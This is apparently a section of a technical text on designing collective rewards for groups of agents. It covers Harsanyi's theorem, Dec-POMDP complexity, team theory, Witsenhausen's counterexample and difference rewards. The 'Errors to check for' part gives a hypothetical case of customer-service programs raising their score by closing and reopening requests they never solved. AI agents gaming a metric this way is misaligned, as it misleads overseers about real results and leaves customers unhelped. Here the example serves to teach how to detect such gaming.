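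**The theorem does not fix the weights.** The weight w₁ is the value to the group of giving member 1 its best outcome and member 2 its worst, and the premises allow different values for it. If the profits in the example are also the shops' utilities, a designer with weights (1, 1, 1) picks A and a designer with weights (1, 2, 2) picks B, and both satisfy every premise. Harsanyi later proposed rescaling the members' utilities to make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the premise of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which member has which level of well-being. Applying this premise requires already being able to compare one member's level with another's.

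### Objections and replies

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the utilities added up in the theorem come from choices between gambles, and nothing guarantees that they measure how well off anyone is. *Lessons from economics* traces several related mistakes to economists' use of "utility" for both a measure of preferences derived from choices and a measure of well-being.

The difference can determine whether A or B is chosen. Suppose each shopkeeper dislikes risk enough to be indifferent between 3.16 euros for certain and an even chance of 10 euros or 1 euro. A logarithmic utility function fits this attitude. The sum of the logarithms is 2.30 for A and 3.87 for B, so B wins, as it does when the profits are multiplied. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with multiplying profits if each member's utility is the logarithm of their profit.

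Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the word "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity that utility could fail to match. On her view, using choices between gambles is a reasonable way to make the word precise, and the dispute is mostly about words. But she accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato agree with Sen that the theorem doesn't prove that utility matches well-being, but they argue that anyone who claims the two *don't* match needs a separate argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that the theorem is informative even if Sen is right, because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. By the theorem, someone who thinks each member should avoid risky gambles with its own well-being should also favour members who have less.

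Part of the problem does not arise for artificial members, because a learner that maximises expected reward already treats its reward as a utility in Harsanyi's sense. That reward still may not measure what the learner's owner cares about, and theorems about adding utilities cannot settle whether it does.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) attacked the second premise instead. Suppose only one of two members can have a benefit worth 1. The group can give it to member 1 or toss a coin for it. The sum is 1 in every case, so a group that maximises the expected sum is indifferent between the two options. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives member 2 a fair chance.

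Mongin and Pivato review Harsanyi's two replies. The first was that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as a person. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute. The second was that chance had already decided who would be member 1 and who would be member 2, so everyone had a fair chance at the start. This works only if a lottery over identities is just like a lottery over outcomes, and later critics deny that it is.

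A designer can't make the group prefer the coin toss in Diamond's example by adjusting the reward function, because a lottery's expected reward is never higher than the reward of its best outcome. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. The theorem implies that, outside special cases, no single reward function of the usual kind expresses the goal of maximising the lowest member's expected return.

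Anyone who uses the minimum or the product must therefore decide whether to combine results within each run or after averaging over runs. Mongin and Pivato give an example, due to Adler and Sanchirico, with two members and a coin toss:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Alternating | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

The minimum within each run is 1 for the steady policy and 0 for the alternating one, while the minimum of the averages is 1 and 2 respectively. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends combining rewards within each run when a single run is what matters, and averaging first when the group will run many times and the rewards accumulate. By that advice, averaging first suits robots that share a lift every day, but not robots that evacuate a building once.

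The theorem also fails when members hold different beliefs. Suppose shop 1 thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, and shop 2 thinks there is a 60% chance of dry weather. If it rains, a joint plan would earn 20 euros for shop 1 and lose 25 euros for shop 2. If it stays dry, the amounts would be reversed. Each shop expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 euros, so both want the plan, although together they are certain to lose 5 euros. Mongin and Pivato call agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs *spurious unanimity*. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) concludes that fixed weights are inappropriate in such cases, and lets the members' priorities shift over time. A designer who owns the whole group can more simply evaluate G with one forecast for everybody.

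### When the reward is just the task

Many groups have a collective reward that isn't built from individual rewards. For example, when three assistant programs have to arrange a call between three colleagues, G is 1 if the programs agree on a time and 0 if they don't.

If every member's reward is G, the choice of combining rule makes no difference. With three members, the sum is 3G, the minimum is G and the product is G³, and all three are highest when the programs succeed. The collective reward also no longer counts the members' welfare, because G depends only on whether the task succeeded. For example, a call at 3 a.m. for one colleague gets the same reward as a call at a reasonable hour for all three.

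Leaving out how each member fares is harmless if nobody has a stake in it, as when several programs search for the same software bug. When members act for different people, the designer has to account for those people's interests. They can add a constraint, such as counting a call as arranged only if it falls within everyone's working day, or subtract a penalty for each inconvenience. Penalties bring back all the questions about units and weights.

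### Subtracting the costs of acting together

Coordination uses resources. Members send messages, run extra computations and wait for one another. If V is the value of the result, the designer can write

G = V − c₁ × messages − c₂ × computing − c₃ × delay

Each c is an exchange rate. Setting c₃ to 0.10 euros per minute, for instance, means the designer would give up 1 euro of profit to finish ten minutes sooner. Only the *extra* costs of coordination affect whether coordinating is worthwhile. The comparison can leave out the computing each robot needs to plan its own route, because that is the same whether or not the robot negotiates over the lift.

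Suppose the robots reach B only by negotiating, at a cost of 6 euros an hour, while A needs no negotiation. Under the sum, B falls from 11 to 5 whoever pays. B's product of 48 is not an amount of euros, so the designer has to subtract the cost from the shops' profits before multiplying them. Splitting the cost equally leaves profits of (2, 2, 1), so B's product falls to 4, below A's 10. Charging all of it to shop 3 would leave that shop with a loss of 3 euros and make the product negative.

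### Errors to check for

The collective reward G can count the same thing more than once. If one robot picks a parcel, another packs it and a third loads it, and each reports one parcel handled, then 100 parcels appear in the total as 300. This changes the ranking of outcomes if G also contains another term, such as a penalty for breakages, which then has a third of its intended influence. Payments between members cause the same error when the designer records the income but not the expense. A plain sum also overcounts when members' own rewards include concern for others. If member 1's reward contains half of member 2's profit, the sum counts that profit one and a half times. Delay is easy to penalise twice, once through the discount factor and again through c₃. The designer can find such errors by following one euro of real gain through the formula and counting how many times it enters.

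Members can sometimes raise the collective reward, G, without improving the result it is meant to measure. Suppose the designer scores a group of customer-service programs by the number of requests they close. One program can close a request unsolved, a second can reopen it, and the first can close it again. Each cycle raises G without helping the customer. Looking at one program at a time may not reveal this, since closing and reopening requests are both normal parts of the job. Before training, the designer should ask whether any combination of members could raise G while the real result stayed the same. During training, somebody should compare G with a measure that the members aren't rewarded for, such as the share of sampled customers who say their problem is solved.

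A high total can hide one member's large loss. An outcome of (20, 1, −8) totals 13, more than either A or B, but shop 3 would be better off leaving the group. The designer should therefore record every member's result next to G, and can set a floor, for example that no shop may end up with less than it would earn alone. A floor is also easier to explain to shop 3 than a set of weights.

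## Describing joint actions and what each member knows

After choosing G, the designer specifies what each member can do and what it knows when it acts. In the simplest case, every member sees the complete state of the world, and the group is mathematically one decision-maker whose actions have several parts.

### When every member sees everything

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of one agent that acts repeatedly in a world it can see. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, and a reward R(s, a). Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, describes a version for groups whose members share one utility function. In this multiagent MDP, a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) takes the place of the single action. The best value obtainable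 from a state is

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The equation is the same as for one agent, but with a longer list of actions. A planner can solve it once and give every member the resulting table. Each member then looks up the current state, finds the best joint action and does its own part.

Even here, ties between equally good joint actions cause trouble. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they may collide if each breaks the tie in its own way. Boutilier discusses two remedies. The designer can impose a convention in advance, such as "keep left", or the members can learn one through repeated encounters. The members can settle such ties one state at a time, so they don't need a convention for the whole policy.

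The number of joint actions, which is 9,765,625 for ten turbines with five angles each, is a bigger obstacle. The number of states grows in the same way. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) also treats the whole group as one large MDP, but assumes that it is *factored*, meaning that each part of the state depends directly on only a few others.

For example, suppose ten turbines stand in a row and each one's wake affects only the next, so that G is a sum of nine terms, one for each neighbouring pair. The planner finds the best setting of turbine 1 for each setting of turbine 2, then the best setting of turbine 2 for each setting of turbine 3, and so on down the row. This takes 9 × 25 = 225 evaluations instead of nearly ten million. In Guestrin and colleagues' method, the structure of the problem also determines which members need to communicate, so the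 designer doesn't have to impose a communication scheme.

### When members see different things

Suppose two robots are carrying a table towards a wall with two doors. One door is locked, and it is equally likely to be either one. Each robot has a sensor that identifies the open door correctly 80% of the time, and the two sensors err independently. The group's reward is 10 if both robots go to the open door, 0 if both go to the locked one, and −10 if they go to different doors, because they then drop the table.

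The Dec-POMDP describes situations like this. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it with the following items.

| Item | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The members | Two robots |
| S | The possible states | Which door is open, and where the robots are |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to member *i* | Go left, go right |
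| P(s′\|s, a₁, …, aₙ) | How the joint action changes the state | The robots arrive at the doors they chose |
| R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) | The collective reward for one step | 10, 0 or −10 |
| Ωᵢ | What member *i* may observe | A reading of "left" or "right" |
| O(o₁, …, oₙ \| a₁, …, aₙ, s′) | The probability of each combination of observations | Both readings correct 64% of the time, one correct 32%, neither 4% |
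| T | The horizon, or number of steps | One decision |

Details vary between versions. For example, observations depend only on the state in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026), but can also depend on the joint action in Bernstein and colleagues' version. In both versions, the designer can compute all the policies together beforehand, because each member is restricted to its own observations only while acting.

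With a single member, the model reduces to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the standard model of one agent with incomplete information. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) explains the difficulty that arises with more than one member: each has to consider what the others might have observed and which policies they would use.

If each robot follows its own sensor, the expected reward is 0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × 0 − 0.32 × 10 = 3.2. If both ignore their sensors and always go left, it is 5, and no other pair of policies does better. Under the best joint policy, the robots therefore ignore readings that are right 80% of the time, because a robot that acts on its own reading is hard for its partner to predict. If the penalty for dropping the table were only 2, following the sensors would be better, since the expected reward would be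 5.76.

### How hard it is to find the best joint policy

A member's policy over several steps is a tree that starts with an action and branches on each possible observation, with another action at the end of each branch. With two possible observations, a three-step tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decisions. If each decision is between two actions, there are 2⁷ = 128 such trees.

| Horizon | Decisions in one tree | Policies per member | Joint policies for two members |
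|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need about 146 years for horizon 5.

The number of policies is only part of the explanation, since a central controller that sees both members' observations has even more policies. At horizon 3 it has 21 decisions with four joint actions each, which gives about 4.4 trillion policies. But it can work backwards from the last step and choose the best joint action after each history separately, so it needs to evaluate only 21 × 4 = 84 options. The planner can't split the problem this way when each member sees only its own observations. Whether a robot should go left after a reading of "left" depends on what its partner would do after each reading it might get, so the planner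 has to choose the two trees together.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with two or more members and a horizon shorter than the number of states, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. By comparison, an MDP takes polynomial time to solve, and exact algorithms for a finite-horizon POMDP take exponential time.

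The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two members. The puzzle is to cover a large square grid with tiles from a fixed list so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. Each member sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it. The group loses a point if they name different tiles for the same position, incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the corner. Neither member knows which position the other has seen, so a perfect policy must contain a solution to the whole puzzle. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has more than a million positions, but the members learn their two positions in only 40 steps, because each step reveals one binary digit. A controller that saw both positions could instead name two compatible tiles each time.

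Accepting a suboptimal solution does not always make the problem easier. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* notes that even finding a locally optimal solution is NP-hard, and *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) cites an earlier proof that approximate solutions can be as hard as exact ones. When there is no final step, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) still describes a method that comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time, which is possible because later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the total.

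These results cover the worst cases, and some groups have an easier structure. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete if the members' observations together reveal the state and no member's actions affect another's part of the state or its observations. Two robots that clean separate buildings meet these conditions, even if the group earns its reward only when both buildings are clean. A modeller should therefore check which members can affect one another's surroundings before choosing a solution method.

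### Team theory and the value of information

Economists studied the same problem as team theory before computer scientists called it a Dec-POMDP. Early works include *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) and Marschak and Radner's book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, separate the designer's choice of information structure from the choice of team decision function. The information structure is a list of functions η₁, …, ηₙ, where ηᵢ(s) is the information that member *i* has in state *s*. The team decision function is a list δ₁, …, δₙ that turns this information into actions, so member *i* does δᵢ(ηᵢ(s)). The value of extra information is the difference between the expected payoff of the best δ with it and that of the best δ without it.

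For the two robots, with a cost of 10 for dropping the table, the comparison is as follows.

| What the robots know | Best joint policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own reading | Both go to a door agreed in advance | 5 |
| Both know robot 1's reading | Both follow it | 8 |
| Both know both readings | Both follow robot 1's reading | 8 |
| Both know which door is open | Both go there | 10 |

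A message from robot 1 is worth 3 units, because both robots can then act on the same reading. A reply from robot 2 is worth nothing, because if the readings agree, the robots would have gone to the door they indicate anyway, and if they disagree, each door is equally likely to be open. A designer who subtracts a penalty from G for each message should therefore let only one robot report.

In Groves and Radner's example, a resource manager divides a scarce input among *n* factories, and each factory's manager makes a local decision, such as which production technique to use. The factory managers observe conditions in their own factories, and the resource manager observes the total supply. In one scheme, the resource manager announces a price and each factory manager replies with the amount they would demand at that price. Groves and Radner prove that this scheme gives the same expected output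 as one in which every factory manager reports all their factory's conditions to the resource manager.

If every manager knew everything, output would be higher still, but the advantage becomes negligible in large teams. Suppose the supply is fixed and the coefficient *q*, which measures how strongly the input and the local decision interact, is 0.5. In the model, exchanging prices and demands then achieves 3n/(3n + 1) of the gain from complete communication for n factories, which is 86% for two factories and 97% for ten. This result depends on output being a quadratic function of the decisions.

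Groves and Radner picture the managers as computers that an engineer programs to maximise the whole system's output, and they leave incentives aside. This omission matters when the members are people or firms, because the team's best decisions do not maximise each factory's own profit.

### When no single member can improve the result

One way to search for a good joint policy is to improve one member's policy at a time, keeping the others fixed, until no member can improve the result alone. Team theorists call the resulting joint policy *person-by-person optimal*. It is an equilibrium when every member's reward is G, but it may not be the best joint policy. Each number in the following table is the collective reward.

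| | Member 2 chooses A | Member 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Member 1 chooses B** | 0 | 6 |

If both members choose B, either one lowers the reward from 6 to 0 by switching alone. A search that changes one member's choice at a time therefore stops there, although both choosing A would give 10. The same can happen with the robots. If both follow their sensors, their expected reward is 3.2. It falls to −1 if one of them switches to always going left, and rises to 5 only if both switch. A planner who compares whole joint policies finds the better option in both cases.

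Radner proved that these traps can't occur in certain *static* teams, where no member's action affects what another member observes. The actions must be numbers that can vary continuously, and the payoff must be a differentiable and concave function of the joint action in every state. (Papers usually state this for costs, which must be convex.) Under some further technical conditions, a person-by-person optimal policy is then the best for the team. Krainak and colleagues later relaxed a technical condition that had ruled out some applications. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes Radner's theorem as the first to connect this kind of one-member-at-a-time condition with the team optimum.

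A concave function has the shape of a single hill. If the hill is smooth, its slope in any direction is a combination of its slopes in the members' individual directions. If no member can climb alone, the ground is level in every direction, and on a single hill that happens only at the top. Suppose two robots choose numbers *a* and *b*, and the reward is

G = 20 − (a − b)² − (a + b − 10)²

At a = b = 3, the reward is 4. Robot 1's best response is a = 5, which raises the reward to 12. Robot 2's best response is then b = 5, which raises it to the maximum of 20.

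Both conditions on the payoff matter. The reward G = min(a, b), where a and b range from 0 to 10, is concave but has a sharp ridge where a = b. At a = b = 3, raising one number alone leaves the reward unchanged, so the robots stay at 3 when they could reach 10. The table of As and Bs fails because its payoff is not concave, even if the members may choose at random. The halfway point between both choosing A and both choosing B is for each member to toss a coin, which gives an expected reward of 4. A concave payoff would give at least 8, the average of 10 and 6.

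### When an action is also a signal

In many groups, one member's action changes what another member observes. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a small problem that shows how much this matters. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes it as follows.

An object starts at a random position X₀ on a line, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Member 1 sees X₀ exactly and can move the object to a new position X₁, with a penalty of k² times the square of the distance moved. Member 2 sees X₁ with random noise of standard deviation 1, then moves the object without a penalty for movement. The group also receives a penalty equal to the square of the object's final distance from zero.

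The problem has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. For a single controller with a complete memory, these features guarantee that a linear rule is optimal. Such a rule moves the object by an amount proportional to the controller's estimate of its position. Witsenhausen showed that this guarantee does not hold for two members with different information.

In the classic case, with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules has an average cost of about 0.96. Member 1 could instead move the object to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side, at an average cost of about 0.40. Member 2 then only has to tell +5 from −5, which it can almost always do because the two points are ten standard deviations of noise apart. The total cost is still about 0.40, less than half that of the linear rules.

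Member 1's move changes the position and also shows member 2 where the object is. A warehouse robot could similarly put parcels down only at marked spots, even when a closer place is free, so that a partner with a poor camera can find them. An engineer who considered only the first robot might remove its detours as a waste of energy.

Control theorists have long known that linear rules are best only for some values of σ and *k*. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, confirmed this numerically by deriving and solving two linked equations that person-by-person optimal policies must satisfy. Lu and Li claim to have found the exact boundary. For σ up to 0.5, linear rules are optimal for every positive *k*. For larger σ, they are optimal only if *k* reaches a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the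 threshold is about 1.98, far above the classic case's *k* = 0.2.

Below the threshold, Lu and Li prove that no optimal policy for member 1 belongs to a very broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes every function definable with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. They don't claim that simpler policies perform noticeably worse, so an engineer can still use a good approximation. They also searched 192 combinations of σ and *k* by computer and found 39 improvements on the best linear rule, all below the predicted boundary. The preprint dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof.

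A communication channel removes the need to signal through actions. If member 2 also received X₀, member 1 could leave the object alone and member 2 could move it to zero, at no cost. More generally, a group has a *partially nested* information structure if, whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second member also has the information the first acted on. Lu and Li report that Ho and Chu showed linear rules are optimal for such groups when the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed.

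Describing the problem differently can also help. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) explains how to turn some dynamic teams into static ones by treating the observations as independent and moving the effect of the actions into the cost function. However, the new cost function may not be convex, so Radner's theorem may still not apply.

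### Recovering a single decision-maker

Members with different information usually have some information in common. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses this common information to model the group as a single decision-maker again.

In the earlier example of the two robots, suppose the penalty for dropping the table is 2 and both robots hear a radio announcement that names one of the doors. A policy for one robot assigns an action to each of the four combinations of announcement and sensor reading. Each robot therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and a direct search covers 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.

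An imaginary coordinator hears the announcement but can't see either sensor. The coordinator gives each robot a *prescription*, which is a rule for turning the private reading into an action. The four possible prescriptions are to go left, go right, follow the sensor, or do the opposite of what it indicates. For each announcement, the coordinator compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions, which makes 32 for the two announcements. Nayyar and colleagues give these numbers for any problem of this form in which every variable has two values.

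The best prescription depends on how reliable the announcement is. The robots earn 5.76 on average by following their sensors, so the coordinator sends both to the named door only if the announcement names the open door more than 57.6% of the time. At 55%, going to the named door would earn 5.5 on average, so the coordinator tells both robots to follow their sensors. At 70%, it sends both to the named door, and they earn 7 on average.

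The coordinator doesn't have to exist. Both robots hear the announcement, so each can work out both prescriptions and apply its own. The same idea works over many steps if the members put part of their data into a memory that all of them can read:

1. The coordinator reads the shared memory and chooses a prescription for each member.
2. Each member applies its prescription to its private data and acts.
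3. The members add new data to the shared memory, according to a fixed protocol.
4. The coordinator updates its probabilities for the state of the world and for every member's private data.

The coordinator is one decision-maker with incomplete information and a perfect memory, so its problem is a POMDP and can be solved with the usual methods. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy of the group corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives an optimal joint policy for the group. Solving the coordinator's problem can also reveal solutions with a simple form that are missed when optimizing one member at a time. If the other members use the shared data in a complicated way, one member may need all of that data to predict them, even though the whole group could do equally well with a short summary.

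How much this helps depends on how soon members share their data. Suppose each member makes one of two observations per step and chooses between two actions. If everyone shares after one step, only the latest observation is private, and a member has 2² = 4 prescriptions at every step. If they share after three steps, there are eight sequences of private observations and 2⁸ = 256 prescriptions. If they never share, the number grows with time, and the coordinator has to choose complete policies in advance, which is the original problem. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several other arrangements that researchers have analysed similarly, including periodic sharing.

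The same distinction applies to language-model agents. A transcript that every agent reads is common information, while a document that only one agent has opened is private. Before relying on the coordinator, the designer should check that all the agents receive the same transcript. If one agent gets a shortened version, it may work out different prescriptions from the others.

### Recent methods for larger problems

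The coordinator's problem can still be too large to solve. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* notes that the problem's size grows exponentially with the numbers of states, actions and observations in the original problem. It instead restricts each member to an *agent state*, a limited summary of its history that the member updates at each step. A member with four possible summaries and two actions has only 2⁴ = 16 fixed rules for choosing an action, however long the task lasts. The paper's algorithm is guaranteed to converge, but a policy based on summaries can be worse than one that uses complete histories.

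Other methods take advantage of special structure, such as interchangeable members. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* proposes to contain the growth by counting how many members follow each policy, without tracking which ones. Ten interchangeable members with five policies each have 1,001 possible sets of counts, compared with 9,765,625 ways to assign policies to named members. The saving disappears if every member has a different role.

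*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) deals with groups in which a joint action always has the same effect in a given state. If observations are also predictable, the only uncertainty is about the starting state, and a fixed joint policy produces only one sequence of events from each possible start. The paper adapts a variant of JESP into IDPP, a solver for large problems of this kind. JESP improves one member's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, so it can stop at an equilibrium like the one in which both members choose B. Planning methods such as these also need the model's probabilities, and a designer who doesn't have them must estimate them or let the members learn by trial and error.

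## Dividing the collective reward among the members

After the designer has chosen G and specified what each member knows, each member still needs a reward to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer posed the inverse problem of finding rewards that lead to a high G, assuming that every member is good at maximising its own. The alternative is to train one learner on a simulation of the whole group and then send each member its part of the policy, but they warn that the result would depend heavily on the accuracy of the simulation's details. Giving each member its own learner avoids the need for this simulation, but the designer then has to choose *n* reward functions.

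### Two criteria for a member's reward

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a group *factored* if whatever helps a member also helps the group. Let gᵢ be member *i*'s reward, and let z and z′ be any two outcomes that differ only in what member *i* does. Then

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

In the two-turbine farm, the upstream turbine's own output fails this test because it is higher when the turbine runs at full power, while the farm's total output is higher when the turbine steers.

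A weaker condition requires only that any change that raises every member's reward also raises G. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a group can meet this condition and still quickly reach the lowest possible G. If each turbine's reward is its own output, the condition holds, because G is the sum of the outputs. But it doesn't cover a change that helps one turbine and hurts the other, such as a return to full power.

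*Learnability* measures how easily a member can see its own effect:

λᵢ = (sensitivity of gᵢ to member *i*) / (sensitivity of gᵢ to all other members)

Each sensitivity is the length of a gradient, so it measures how much the reward changes when those members' behaviour changes slightly. The upstream turbine's own output has infinite learnability, because the other turbine doesn't affect it. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) calls the same two properties *alignment* and *sensitivity*.

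### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

A shared reward is always factored, because gᵢ is G itself, but its weakness is learnability. Suppose G is the sum of contributions from 100 members, and these vary independently from trial to trial, each with a variance of 1. One member has two actions, and the better one adds 0.5 more on average. The member tries each action *m* times and compares the average rewards. If the reward has variance *v*, the standard error of that comparison is √(2v/m). The true difference of 0.5 is twice the standard error when *m* is 32v.

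If the member could see its own contribution, *v* would be 1 and 32 trials of each action would be enough. The shared reward also contains the other 99 contributions, so *v* is 100 and the member needs 3,200 trials of each action. The learnability of the shared reward is 1/√99, or about 0.1.

A member can also learn the wrong behaviour from noise in the reward. Yliniemi and colleagues describe an agent that does nothing while other agents' good actions raise the shared reward, so it learns to keep doing nothing. Xu and colleagues suspected a similar problem in the apple-picking world CleanUp.

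Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that relies only on a global reward needs a number of real-world examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of members. With access to local rewards, some algorithms need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of members. Going from 10 members to 1,000 multiplies the first requirement by about 100 and the second by about 3.

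*Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) compares shared reward to stock options. Options give every employee a reason to help the company, but they usually work better in small companies, because employees of a large one can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

### The difference reward

The *difference reward* removes much of this noise. It is G minus what G would have been if the member had been absent or had taken a fixed default action:

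Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here z₋ᵢ is what the other members did, and cᵢ is member *i*'s default. Wolpert and colleagues call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

Suppose member *i* switches from action *a* to action *b* while the others keep theirs. The subtracted term contains only the others' actions and the default, so it is the same in both cases and cancels:

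Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a)

The difference reward therefore ranks the member's actions in the same order as G. If the upstream turbine's default is "off", the downstream turbine receives undisturbed wind in the default case and yields 7 units.

| Upstream turbine | G | G with the upstream turbine off | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at full | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Steers | 15 | 7 | 8 |

A turbine that maximises its difference reward will steer. Tumer and Agogino note that the argument works for any subtracted quantity that doesn't depend on the member's own action. A designer can therefore make some errors in estimating that quantity without changing the turbine's choice. If an engineer wrongly estimates the downstream turbine's undisturbed output at 5 units, the rewards become 9 for not steering and 10 for steering, so the turbine still steers.

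In the example with 100 members, subtracting G computed without a member from the full G leaves exactly that member's contribution, so 32 trials are enough again. When members interact, some noise remains. For example, the downstream turbine's difference reward is 6 if the upstream turbine steers and 4 if it runs at full power. In general, a group can't be factored and also give every member a reward that the others don't affect.

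### Where the members settle

Under difference rewards, when one member alone changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as G. This makes the group an *exact potential game* with G as its potential. In these games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996, the potential is a single function whose change equals the change in any player's reward when that player alone changes its action.

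At a joint action that maximises G, no member can raise G alone, so no member can raise its own reward either. Every maximum of G is therefore an equilibrium. If the members improve their actions one at a time, each improvement raises G, so they never return to an earlier joint action. If the number of joint actions is finite, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

That equilibrium may not maximize G. As in the earlier table of As and Bs, two members can get stuck at B when both choosing A would be better, because a member that switches alone lowers G and its own difference reward by the same amount. Tumer and Agogino write that rewards of this type align equilibria with the optimum of G, but their general result is only that the equilibria are local maxima. Difference rewards make a member's effect on G easier to detect, but they don't help two members switch together.

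### Members that act over several steps

When a task has several steps, removing a member can change who does what later. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert give an example with two agents on a row of six squares. Counting from the left, agent 1 is on the first square, a token worth 10 is on the third, agent 2 is on the fourth, and a token worth 5 is on the sixth. Each agent has two moves.

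If each agent's reward is the value of the tokens it collects, agent 2 takes the token worth 10 and agent 1 arrives too late. The total is 10, and neither agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own moves. The best total is 15, with agent 1 taking the token worth 10 and agent 2 taking the one worth 5.

The difference reward leads to the better result. When agent 2 takes the token worth 10, it receives 10 at the first step and −10 at the second, because agent 1 then reaches the empty square, where it would otherwise have found the token. Agent 2's total is 0, whereas going right for the smaller token gives it 5.

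Sometimes the other members' later actions depend on what the removed member did. Suppose one robot opens a door and another goes through it to fetch a parcel worth 10. If the designer removes the first robot from the record but keeps the second robot's trip, the subtracted term is also 10. The first robot then receives 0, the same as if it had done nothing, and the group is no longer factored.

Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by resetting everything that the member's behaviour affects, which they call its *effect set*. In the example, this includes the second robot's trip, so the subtracted term falls to 0 and the first robot receives 10. Because the reset is only a calculation, the resulting sequence of events need not be physically possible, and the designer doesn't have to simulate what would have happened without the member. The designer does need to know which later actions the member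 influenced.

### Choosing the default action

Any fixed default leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but some defaults remove more noise than others. Suppose stronger wind on some days raises every output by 20%.

| Default for the upstream turbine | Full, normal day | Full, windy day | Steers, normal day | Steers, windy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 7 | 8.4 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Full power | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

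If the default is "off", a turbine that runs at full power on a windy day and steers on a normal day receives 8.4 and then 8, and may learn that steering is worse. Steering always gives a higher reward than running at full power when full power is the default.

Tumer and Agogino found that a default close to the member's expected action usually makes learning easier than removing the member. One such default is the average of the member's possible actions. If there are three, the designer can write the third as (0, 0, 1) and the average as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). No member can take a third of each action, so the formula for the collective reward G must also make sense for fractions.

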